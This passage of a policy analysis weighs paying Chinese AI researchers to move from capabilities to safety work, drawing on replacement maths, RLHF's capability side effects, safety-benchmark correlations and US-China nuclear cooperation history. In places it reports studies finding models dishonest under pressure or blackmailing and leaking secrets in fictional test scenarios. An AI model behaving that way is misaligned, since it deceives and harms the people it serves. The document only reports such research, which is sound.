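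Senior researchers may refuse a grant because they have the largest pay packages to lose and often have the most influence over the models they build. If one does accept, her colleagues will still know what she taught them. A laboratory where her deputy has worked beside her for three years may recover sooner than her reputation suggests.

### What institutions do with the money they save

The two formulas leave out fungibility. In the 200-person programme, 50 researcher-years would have gone to safety without the grant. Suppose universities and institutes had been paying for all 50 and can now spend that money elsewhere.

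If they spend a share f of the savings on capabilities work that costs the same per researcher-year, they add 50 × f researcher-years of that work. At f = 0.12, they add 6, which cancels the programme's net diversion. At f = 0.25, they add 12.5, which leaves China with 6.5 more researcher-years of capabilities work than before.

This problem gets worse as r or u rises. If researchers are easier to replace, the grant diverts less capabilities work, so less freed money is needed to cancel the diversion. If the grant pays for more existing safety work, it frees more money. A foundation could bring u close to zero by funding only people who had no other way to do safety research. Its grant would then free very little money and add nearly 100 researcher-years of safety work instead of 50.

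A laboratory can also use part-time grants to hire replacements. If the foundation takes over half the pay of two researchers who stay on the laboratory's staff, the laboratory saves a full salary and can use it to hire another capabilities researcher. The foundation has then in effect paid for a replacement, which reduces the net number of researchers it draws away from capabilities work. The foundation could make this harder by requiring grantees to move to a separate institution, though the laboratory would still save their salaries.

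### Would the grants encourage people to join laboratories?

Paying people to leave capabilities work could give others a reason to enter it. For example, a graduate in Shanghai who wants to do safety research might find that the best grants require two years at a frontier laboratory. To qualify, she might take a job there training models. After two years, with friends at the laboratory, a good salary and unvested shares, she might decide to stay.

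Existing safety researchers might also resent the programme. If a former capabilities researcher receives $300,000 while a colleague who always worked on safety gets $50,000, the colleague may conclude that she should have started in capabilities work. Some people could threaten to join a capabilities laboratory unless a funder supported them.

The danger of drawing people into capabilities work depends on how much the grants add to what laboratories already offer. Someone who can earn 3 million yuan a year training models hardly needs the chance of a later grant as a reason to do it. The grants would matter more to people who preferred safety work but could not find a job in it, so funding them directly would remove much of the incentive to work on capabilities first.

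Easy replacement also weakens the objection that people might join laboratories to qualify for a grant, because they would often take places that other applicants would have filled. If the laboratories could have filled 80 percent of those places anyway, 30 extra entrants would add 6 researcher-years of capabilities work a year, enough to cancel the illustrative programme's diversion. When replacement is harder, each new entrant adds more capabilities work, but each departing grantee also removes more.

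The Soviet programmes were less vulnerable to this because nobody could gain experience of Soviet weapons work after the Soviet Union collapsed. An AI foundation could create a similar limit by accepting only people who had joined a laboratory before the foundation announced its programme. But if it later moved the cutoff date to include newer researchers, students might expect it to do so again.

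The programme could also pay slightly less than laboratories do. This would mainly attract people who already wanted to leave, and give others little financial reason to join. But some of those recruits would have left without a grant, which lowers c. Restricting the programme to a few senior people would avoid this and make it harder to exploit, since a graduate cannot plan on becoming one of the country's leading model builders in order to qualify.

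### When AI does some of the research

The formulas assume that people do the research, which is becoming less true. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, though people still supervised that work. The company used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure, so independent researchers would need to check it. The figure may also be a poor guide to Chinese laboratories, which have different models and less computing power.

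If AI can take over part of a departing researcher's job, her laboratory has less need to hire a replacement. If that raised r from 0.8 to 0.9, the illustrative diversion would fall from 6 researcher-years to 3. AI may more easily replace someone who mainly runs experiments than someone who decides which experiments are worth running, so automation could make senior researchers matter even more.

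Safety researchers could use the same tools. If AI agents let each researcher run twice as many useful experiments, the 50 added researcher-years of safety work would produce as much as 100 do today. But the researchers would need enough computing power to run the agents, so a foundation might do better to fund fewer salaries and more computing time. It would then have to check how grantees used that time, because they could also use it to train more capable models.

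## Can safety research be separated from capabilities research?

Some safety research, such as work on checking how much computing power a training run used, does little to advance capabilities, but other safety research has made AI products much more useful. Safety and capabilities work also require many of the same skills, so a researcher who learns to do safety research on a foreign grant can later use those skills to build stronger models.

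A capability externality is a side effect of safety research that makes AI systems more capable. Suppose a foundation pays a team in Beijing to stop a model from inventing facts. If the team succeeds, the model becomes safer, but the company that owns it also gets a better product.

### How a safety method improved chatbots

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. In chess the reward can simply be winning, but nobody can write a formula for a good answer to a medical question. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* gives this as the reason for the method. RLHF learns the reward from people's choices in four steps:

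1. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text.
2. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. People do this many thousands of times.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If A is one point ahead, it is 73 percent.
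4. The first model writes many more answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, since it may otherwise learn strange answers that the reward model overrates.

The person in the second step may prefer an answer that refuses to explain how to make a poison, and may also prefer one that explains a tax form clearly. The same training teaches the model to do both, so a method for making models behave well also makes them more helpful.

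Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, was the first author of the 2017 paper that introduced a prototype of RLHF. According to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, he saw RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano defended his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, but he also wrote that RLHF research is not automatically good for the world and that people should stop treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment.

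*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, argued that RLHF still mattered little to companies' income, because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good behaviour, worked nearly as well. A critic found this hard to believe, since RLHF seemed to be almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. The critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value.

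The $10 billion figure is only a guess. ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, so it is hard to tell how much of its popularity came from RLHF.

Christiano answered that somebody else would probably have done the same work. He said John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and he expected Schulman would have turned to language models anyway and found RLHF or something equally good.

Suppose companies would have developed RLHF on their own a year later. The early research then brought both the capability gain and the safety gain forward by a year. Capabilities researchers got better products sooner, and safety researchers got an extra year to work on the next problem. Christiano thought that head start was valuable, but he took seriously the objection that most of the follow-up research did not work well on GPT-3. Safety researchers may therefore have been unable to do much with the extra time.

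The same goes for any safety method that Chinese companies already want for their products. The longer they would have taken to develop it themselves, the more a grant adds to both safety and capability.

Most safety research probably advances capabilities much less than RLHF did. Safety researchers are far fewer than capabilities researchers, and they are not trying to make models more capable. But one method like RLHF could advance capabilities more than a hundred ordinary safety projects, so a foundation can't rely on the average project's effect being small.

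### Do safety scores rise with capability?

A foundation would like to know in advance which safety subjects are closely tied to capabilities. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether more capable models also score better on safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models on safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then combined each model's 12 scores into one using principal component analysis, a statistical method that weights the scores to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The combined score captured about 71 percent of that variation.

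Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

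| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognising everyday moral rules | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answering very hard science questions, for research on supervising advanced AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Coping with deliberately confusing text | ANLI | 81.5% |
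| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards | Three sets of attacks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

In one study, around half of the safety benchmarks examined were closely tied to capability. A grant to improve scores on one of these might add little safety, because the scores would probably rise anyway as companies built more capable models.

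A grantee could raise its model's score on some safety benchmarks by making the model more capable. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress, and they warn that researchers may do it to win grants. A laboratory in Beijing could request a grant to improve its model's TruthfulQA score, spend it on a larger model, and accurately report a higher score.

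These correlations don't measure capability externalities directly, because they compare different models. To measure an externality, a funder would need to know how making a particular model safer changed its capabilities. A team might improve a model's TruthfulQA score by teaching it to admit ignorance, without making it better at anything else. Research on jailbreaks might produce a training method that also works for coding, even though jailbreak resistance is negatively correlated with capability.

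Whether safety research can be separated from capabilities research can depend as much on the choice of measure as on the subject. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure of errors in probabilities where lower is better, gives the first model 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) and the second 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4), only because the first answers correctly more often.

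Ren and colleagues found that language models' Brier scores had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration error alone. A foundation that funded research to improve Brier scores could therefore be funding more knowledgeable models.

A funder could better distinguish safety gains from capability gains by requiring grantees to test the same model for both before and after their work. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) shows how this might look. Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes. When Meta's Llama-3.3-70B was under pressure to lie, the best of three versions of the technique raised its share of honest answers from 53.6 to 81.2 percent. A bigger model can't explain that gain, because the model was the same throughout.

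Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will follow such rules voluntarily, since earlier fields gradually stopped following them. A funder has more power here than a research community because it can write the tests into the contract.

The models in the 2024 study are now old, and the study did not cover interpretability. Later studies use newer models, and most find that safety does not reliably improve with capability:

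- *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested 27 models and found that those trained with more computing power were more accurate but less honest under pressure. The correlation between computing power and honesty was −59.9 percent.
- *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no relation between how highly users rated a model and how safely it behaved, with a correlation of about 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1.
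- *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.
- *LPS-Bench* (2026) found the opposite for AI agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. Models that followed instructions better were generally safer, though the comparison left out tasks that the agents failed to complete.

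*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured link between capability and safety depends on the choice of models and tests. Among 21 models, those with more academic knowledge were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety). In a wider comparison of 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety from one developer to another. That fits the idea that developers can make a model safer without changing how much it knows, though the study can't show what caused the differences.

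A model can also look safer because it has become less useful. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. No single "safety" ability explained the results well, so the researchers used three: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling harm that depends on context. A grantee could therefore improve one safety score while making another worse.

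These later findings give a funder who wants more safety some reason for optimism. If capable models are still dishonest, companies won't necessarily fix this just by building more capable ones, so a grant is more likely to add to safety. But the findings don't show whether a solution would also improve capabilities.

### Which subjects carry less risk?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, judges research subjects by what they involve instead of by benchmark scores. It considers four risks of working with a rival. The research could advance AI capabilities worldwide, or help the rival more than its partner. It could reveal sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. The paper rates four areas of research against these risks:

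| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps the rival more | Reveals sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

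A verification method could, for example, confirm how much computing power a developer used for a training run. Such a method would not help anyone train a better model, and the two sides can agree beforehand on what it will check.

Shared protocols mostly consist of what researchers already know. For example, two countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, so that their reports mean the same thing. Bucknall and colleagues think such protocols are unlikely to improve anyone's models, though countries sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies.

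A shared computing cluster for safety experiments could also be used to train more capable models. If one partner misused it this way, the others might notice, but only if they could see what was running on it.

Evaluations measure what a model can do, and finding its limits often requires getting the best possible performance out of it. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. That instruction helps evaluators find dangerous abilities, but it also helps anyone who wants a more capable model.

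These ratings are judgements about cooperation between rivals in general. None of the four areas includes training methods like RLHF, although Bucknall and colleagues give RLHF as an example of a capability externality. The low ratings therefore don't show that alignment research as a whole is safe to fund.

Interpretability and robustness are also missing from their table, so the next table rates them on the same four tests. The ratings are not from Bucknall and colleagues, and assume that the researchers publish their results and use models anyone can download.

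| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps the rival more | Reveals sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Minimal | Minimal to moderate |
| Robustness to jailbreaks | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Moderate |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | Moderate | Moderate | Minimal | Minimal |

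Interpretability gets a middling rating for advancing capabilities because someone who understands why a model fails may be able to fix the failure, whether it is a tendency to lie or a weakness in arithmetic. Activation steering can make a model more honest, but the same technique might also weaken its refusals.

Robustness has two rows because Ren and colleagues found very different results for two kinds of it. Resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability, so research on it seems less likely to be capabilities work labelled as safety. But researchers have to develop working attacks to test a defence, and someone could misuse those attacks. Coping with unusual inputs is much closer to ordinary capability. Image models' scores on a set of naturally confusing photographs had a 97.9 percent correlation with their general accuracy. Similarly, making a driving system handle snow better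 improves both its safety and its general driving ability.

### Can the skills be separated?

Skills are harder to separate than results. Much of the work on training a model is the same whatever the researcher wants it to learn. Here is how the work might compare for someone improving a model's coding and someone improving its refusals:

| Task | Capabilities researcher | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
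| Prepare data | Collect programming problems and working solutions | Collect dangerous requests and good refusals |
| Train the model | Reward programs that pass their tests | Reward refusals of dangerous requests and helpful answers to harmless ones |
| Check the result | See whether it solves new problems | See whether it withstands new attacks |
| Keep the system running | Find out why a training run on many chips has failed | Do the same, usually on a smaller run |

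The overlap between safety and capabilities work that helps capabilities researchers switch to safety also makes it easier for them to go back. A researcher who spent two years improving how models refuse harmful requests would gain experience that a frontier laboratory would pay for.

AI tools, like researchers, can contribute to both safety and capabilities work. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* argues that an AI assistant good enough to help with alignment research would almost certainly help with AI research in general. A foundation that paid for such an assistant would have to control who used it and for what.

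Some safety work needs different skills from capabilities research. Verification draws on cryptography and hardware security, and tests for biological misuse need biologists. Someone who has spent five years training language models may have little to offer on tamper-proof chips. But a foundation that funds cryptographers because their results carry less risk will probably draw few people away from capabilities work. The safety subjects that contribute least to capabilities may therefore be poor choices for slowing a rival.

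Nobody seems to have published good figures on how many people move between safety and capabilities jobs, in China or elsewhere. Job titles would be an unreliable guide, because a researcher can join a frontier laboratory to work on safety, or change what she works on without changing employers.

In 2023 a manager at a charitable fund that supports AI safety research acknowledged that some of its grantees had gone on to work at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The manager didn't say how many had, or how many of them did capabilities work there. The fund had not kept good records of its grants' harmful side effects, so it could not easily have worked this out.

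A colleague at the same fund argued that a shortage of grants was probably leading more people to join Anthropic. The colleague knew people applying for capabilities jobs there because they wanted secure work close to safety and could find nothing else. ChinaTalk described a similar shortage of safety jobs in Beijing. Grants might keep some people out of capabilities work at first but train others to do it later.

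A foundation can estimate how much capabilities work it adds when researchers it trained in safety later move to capabilities teams. Suppose it pays 50 graduates for two years, which gives 100 researcher-years of safety work. Ten of them then join capabilities teams for five years each, and could not have got those jobs without the training. That is 50 researcher-years of capabilities work. If the teams would have filled 80 percent of those places with equally good people anyway, the training adds only 10 researcher-years. The foundation could accept that if it wanted safety research, but it would have sped up the rival slightly.

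Skills can spread widely from a foreign-funded laboratory, as they did in China from Microsoft Research Asia. The laboratory opened in 1998, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the laboratory led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced AI worldwide. Microsoft did not set up the laboratory for safety research, so a safety institute might have less effect. But one that hired equally able people would also train people whom Chinese companies wanted.

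### Does this defeat the proposal?

The argument against funding is that safety and capabilities research are too closely connected, so paying for one in China means paying for the other. That is a serious problem for a funder who wants to slow China down.

In the 200-person programme from the previous section, the grants added 50 researcher-years of safety work and took 6 from capabilities work after replacements. If each added researcher-year of safety work helps capabilities as much as 0.1 researcher-years of capabilities work would, the grants also add the equivalent of 5 researcher-years to capabilities, leaving a net reduction of 1. If the ratio is above 0.12, the programme speeds up capabilities. Nobody has measured this ratio, but the fund manager's colleague guessed that research aimed at a goal is about ten times as effective as research that helps by accident, which implies a ratio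 of about 0.1.

Recruiting a few senior researchers could reduce capabilities work even if their safety research had larger side effects. Ten of them would add at most 10 researcher-years of safety work, while their laboratories would lose 7 researcher-years of capabilities work. If each researcher-year of safety work advanced capabilities as much as 0.1 researcher-years of capabilities work, the side effects would cancel at most 1 of those 7. However, people who know how to build leading models might produce safety methods that are unusually useful for capabilities work, so 0.1 may be too low for them.

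Where the research happens matters less if the results are public. A Chinese company can read a paper from London as easily as one from Beijing. A funder who objects to published safety research in China because it might help Chinese models should therefore object almost as much to publishing the same research at home. Location still matters mainly because researchers learn things by doing the work that they never write down.

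Some capability gain may be acceptable to a funder who wants safer AI. Sheehan's example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable is an easy case. The decision is harder when a safety method leads people to use AI much more. Suppose a method cuts the harm from each use by 25 percent. Total harm still falls if use grows by less than about a third, but if use doubles, total harm rises by 50 percent (0.75 × 2 = 1.5).

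This calculation suits common harms, such as bad medical advice, but is much less informative about a single catastrophe or about military power. A government might accept a few more cases of bad advice in China to reduce the chance of a model escaping human control. Or it might refuse any improvement in a model that the Chinese army could use.

A safety method can also spread more easily if it makes models more capable. Companies adopted RLHF partly because customers preferred the resulting models, and they have less reason to use a method that makes their products worse. Chinese companies mostly pay for safety work that regulators or customers demand, so a foreign funder might find that they use only the methods with some commercial value. But a better safety method might also lead a company to release a more dangerous model sooner.

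The disagreement comes down to assumptions that nobody has tested well:

- **A funder who wants to slow a rival** must assume that laboratories struggle to replace the people they lose, that safety research has small side effects, and that few grantees later use their new skills on capabilities.
- **A funder who wants more safety** can accept easy replacement and some side effects. But it must assume that the research would not have happened anyway, that developers will use it, and that the safety gain is worth more than any gain in capability.
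- **An opponent of both** must assume that the grants would cause a capability gain that China would not otherwise get soon, and that this gain would do more harm than the safety research prevents.

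## What does the funding country risk, and would its laws allow the payment?

The funding country risks paying for knowledge, skills and contacts that help a rival build better AI, including AI for its armed forces. The risk depends mostly on what the researchers study and what they receive besides money. US law does not seem to forbid every payment to a researcher in China, but it restricts who can receive some kinds of funding and what a funder can send with it.

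### The case against paying

An American foundation that pays a laboratory in Beijing to make its models more reliable may also make them more useful to the Chinese military. RAND compares safety research to seatbelts and brakes, which can also let people drive faster. China could become a stronger competitor, put slightly safer but still unreliable systems into weapons and set off a crisis, or have an accident large enough to harm people in other countries.

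Some safety research could help a rival more directly. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could also help someone train a model to do so. RLHF can teach a model Communist Party ideology just as it can teach a model to value free speech.

RAND partly accepts the objection that China's researchers are good enough to discover most of this themselves, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress becomes much faster. A funder who expects the race to be decided quickly should therefore worry more about what they give away than one who expects decades of competition.

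Host laboratories may also prefer the projects that help them most. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, discovered this when he tried to restart cooperation with China's weapons scientists in 2004. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the Americans mainly wanted to work on counter-terrorism and securing nuclear material. Hu Side, a former head of the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons, told him that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees did that kind of work.

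Hu's academy was more interested in basic science. He said openly that working with the Americans would let China improve its science at lower cost. He believed the two sides could work together without touching classified subjects, and Hecker thought the United States would benefit too. A Chinese AI company might similarly welcome a grant to study how its models learn and show little interest in one for reporting accidents. A funder that wanted to keep its partner happy could gradually shift its funding to the research that most improves the partner's models.

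### Song-Chun Zhu's grants

American opponents of funding Chinese AI researchers can already cite the well-known case of Song-Chun Zhu. Tatlow (2023) reported in Newsweek's *How the U.S. Funded China's AI Ambitions* that the US government had given at least $30 million in grants for research Zhu led. He directed an AI centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, and now works in China, where he has compared AI's military importance to that of the atomic bomb.

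The Pentagon kept funding Zhu while he set up a parallel institute near Wuhan and took a post at a Beijing university whose main goal is to support military research. He had also joined a Chinese talent programme whose members are expected to pass knowledge and technology to China. *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that he joined in 2010 and moved to China in 2020.

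The funders gave Newsweek different explanations. The National Science Foundation said it learned near the end of Zhu's funding that his foreign ties posed risks. The Defense Department said that many researchers had worked on the grants and that international collaboration helped the United States recruit talented people, including from China. It also said it had rules on disclosure and conflicts of interest.

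In January 2024, Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives opened an inquiry, writing that "ceasing federal government support for Chinese AI development is a critical national security imperative" (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024). They were especially concerned about two Office of Naval Research grants from 2021, together worth $1.2 million. The committee says the grants went to a project Zhu had once led, while Senator Ernst's office says he was still the principal investigator. The difference matters because money for his former colleagues in Los Angeles would have helped China less than money for Zhu himself.

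A ban on funding people after they move to China would have stopped at most those two grants, which made up no more than 4 percent of the total. To stop more, the agencies would have had to act on his ties to China while he was still at UCLA.

We can't tell from this how much China gained from the grants. Zhu might have built a similar career with other funding, and his American colleagues and students presumably learned from the same projects. The government also wasn't trying to redirect anyone when it paid Zhu to do AI research in California, and he left only later.

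A safety grant in Beijing would avoid some of these problems and make others worse. The funder would know from the start where the researcher lived and could choose a subject with little military value. But the researcher would already be within reach of the Chinese government, and the programme could quickly grow large. Paying 200 frontline researchers for half their time, as in the earlier example, would cost about $30 million a year, which is roughly what Zhu's projects received over about two decades.

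### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

The United States has helped a rival make dangerous technology safer before. In the early 1960s it shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* says this was possible because both countries would benefit from preventing an accidental war, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

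The United States was adopting the locks itself. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy decided to buy them for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. A rival has more reason to trust a safety measure if the country offering it also relies on it.

Harold Agnew, who led Los Alamos two directors before Hecker, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links, and he took the request back to Washington. According to Hecker, Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. The treaty had not existed when the United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union.

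Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia might have helped China with the locks instead. If it did, the refusal may only have delayed China while depriving the United States of a chance to build a relationship with the people who controlled Chinese weapons.

Making a weapon less likely to go off by accident can still increase the overall danger if a government trusts the safeguard enough to take more risks. RAND says American officials decided against sharing the locks with Pakistan partly because they feared Pakistan would then keep its weapons closer to readiness.

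A funder could look for AI safety methods that, like the early locks, are easy to explain, useful to both sides, and of little help in building a stronger system. A standard way to report accidents might qualify, but a new training method like RLHF probably would not. The Soviet case is also a precedent only for sharing an idea, which the United States could do without funding Soviet weapons laboratories.

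### What the nuclear laboratories exchanged

In the 1990s American and Chinese nuclear scientists worked on joint projects. The State Department asked for the programme in July 1994, after more than a decade of visits between scientists. Prindle (1998), who managed the China programmes at Sandia National Laboratories, describes the projects from the American side in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. Each country contributed its own people and equipment, and no American money went to China.

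In the summer of 1998, the two sides held their main project, a demonstration near Beijing of how to protect and keep track of nuclear material. China provided a vault-like room, the material and instruments for measuring it without damaging it. The Americans provided sensors, a computer for monitoring entry and alarms, and software for keeping records of the material.

Other projects involved less equipment. Scientists compared computer models of how material spreads through the atmosphere, which could help detect nuclear tests. At a workshop in Beijing in August 1997, Americans explained how their weapons laboratories help the government decide which nuclear technology to control. Eighteen Chinese scientists travelled 28 hours to attend. The US embassy called the workshop its "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear programme.

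The Chinese scientists could turn projects down. The Americans proposed comparing the vibrations from mining explosions in both countries, so that nobody would mistake the explosions for nuclear tests. One Chinese institute declined because the data might reveal the size of China's past tests.

Officials from six US government bodies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Council, oversaw the programme. Hecker thought this made it too narrow. The State Department limited the first projects to nonproliferation and safeguards. The tighter controls reduced the chance of leaking secrets, but the laboratories lost the close contact they had built with China's weapons researchers, who were among the people the Americans most wanted to know.

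Training visits seem to have produced a clear safety benefit. By July 1994 five Chinese specialists had completed long stays at American laboratories to learn how to measure and account for nuclear material. Hecker says they became the foundation of China's safeguards system, which China first applied to its two nuclear power plants. If he is right, training a few well-placed people made a large difference, and an AI programme might have a similar effect by training the people who write China's testing standards, even if it drew nobody away from capabilities work.

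The contact was a much less reliable way to find out what China was doing. Hecker visited the weapons academy in October 1994 and found its scientists open, even about the Tiananmen Square protests. He thought the visit gave the United States more insight into China's weapons programme than it had ever had. But that same week, the academy carried out a nuclear test he knew nothing about. Visiting AI scientists could likewise have frank conversations with their hosts without learning that a secret training run was under way.

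American visitors had also mixed science with intelligence. Three of the five Americans who visited China's test site in 1990 worked in intelligence analysis. The Chinese knew that only the other two were full weapons scientists, but still gave the group extraordinary access. A less trusting government might have treated the visit as spying.

### The Cox Report

The exchanges stopped after a US congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing nuclear secrets. Congress had set up the committee in 1998 to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. The investigation expanded to the nuclear laboratories that October because of documents that a Chinese informant had brought to the CIA in Taiwan in 1995. The documents contained details of the W-88, an advanced American submarine-launched warhead.

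In a classified report completed in January 1999, the committee concluded that China had stolen the designs of America's most advanced nuclear weapons. In March the New York Times reported that the FBI suspected a scientist at Los Alamos. The laboratory fired the scientist, Wen Ho Lee, two days later, and prosecutors then charged him with moving large amounts of restricted data to an insecure computer.

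Prosecutors never charged Lee with spying for China. He spent months in solitary confinement, pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and received an apology from the judge. The newspaper later admitted that it had not been sceptical enough of its government sources. Hecker still considers Lee's security violations egregious, but says nobody has proved the claims of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

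China had, however, obtained some classified information by spying. Hecker summarises the findings of a panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah, which reviewed the damage for the head of US intelligence in 1999. The panel thought the information had probably helped China choose better paths for developing weapons. It thought China had more likely used the information to inform its own designs than to copy American warheads. At that time, the panel saw no evidence that the stolen secrets had improved China's deployed weapons.

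The controversy therefore lends some support to worries about espionage, but gives little reason to blame the exchanges for it, because a document from a spy doesn't show where the spy got it. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, rejects the committee's suggestion that contacts between the weapons scientists were uncontrolled, and says elaborate controls were in place from the beginning. Livermore took part in the exchanges, so it had a reason to defend them, as does Hecker. But Prindle had described the oversight before the Cox Report came out.

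The Jeremiah panel advised the government to assess the value of scientific contacts separately, since such contacts might improve safety and nonproliferation. Congress and government agencies discouraged the contacts anyway, and China cut off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. The United States lost its direct connection to the Chinese weapons complex, and Hecker doesn't know how much of the improved security practice spread there.

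For AI funders, the programme's political lesson may be more useful than its lesson about spying. The programme sent no money to China and avoided most sensitive subjects, and the government supervised it closely, yet it collapsed within months of an accusation. A programme that paid salaries at Chinese AI laboratories would be easier to attack. If a grantee's former employer later released a model that helped the Chinese army, critics could blame the programme long before anyone knew whether the grant had contributed.

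### Protocols first, or technical work?

In January 2025, RAND responded to these dangers by suggesting cooperation on how organisations manage AI risks, while probably avoiding joint technical research. American and Chinese experts could, for example, compare ways of reporting accidents, agree on which AI abilities should cause special concern, or discuss how to run an AI safety institute. These conversations would reveal much less about how to build advanced models than joint technical research would.

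The United States might also learn something from China. RAND thinks the United States clearly leads in technical safety research, so technical knowledge would flow mostly towards China. But all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing how such a system might work.

Following this advice would rule out most of the redirection proposal. A researcher who has spent years training language models may not want to write reporting procedures, and that work would need few people. A programme limited to protocols could build useful contacts and perhaps improve safety practices, but it would produce little of the technical research that a safety funder wants and, on net, draw almost no researchers away from capabilities work.

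RAND also gives the best reason to engage despite the risks. It argues that earlier engagement between American and Soviet experts helped make cooperation on permissive action links possible, and that the lack of it made cooperation with China and Pakistan harder. If a serious AI danger appears, scientists who already know each other may be able to respond faster because they would know whom to call and have some idea whether to believe the answer.

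The laboratory exchanges support part of this argument. Years of visits came before the joint projects, and many of those visits began through personal ties between scientists. Prior contact may be necessary for some kinds of cooperation, but these relationships were not strong enough to save the programme when American politics turned against it.

A gradual approach could start with protocols and add technical projects as each side learned more about the other. Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear policy, suggested restarting the laboratory exchanges with "less sensitive activities", according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). For AI, the next step after protocols might be research on verification, which carries less risk than most technical safety work. A gradual approach would suit a funder who wants contact and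 eventually more safety research. It would be of little use for slowing China down, because it would take years to reach the people who train leading models.

### Which payments could the law stop?

Whether American law would allow the funding depends on what the funder provides and to whom, because the law treats a salary, a computer chip and a share in a company differently. There was no general ban on working with Chinese AI researchers when Bucknall and colleagues reviewed the subject in 2025. They found that American and Chinese researchers worked together more than researchers from any other two countries, including on AI safety. But a grant would face more checks than writing a paper together, which doesn't require either side to pay the other.

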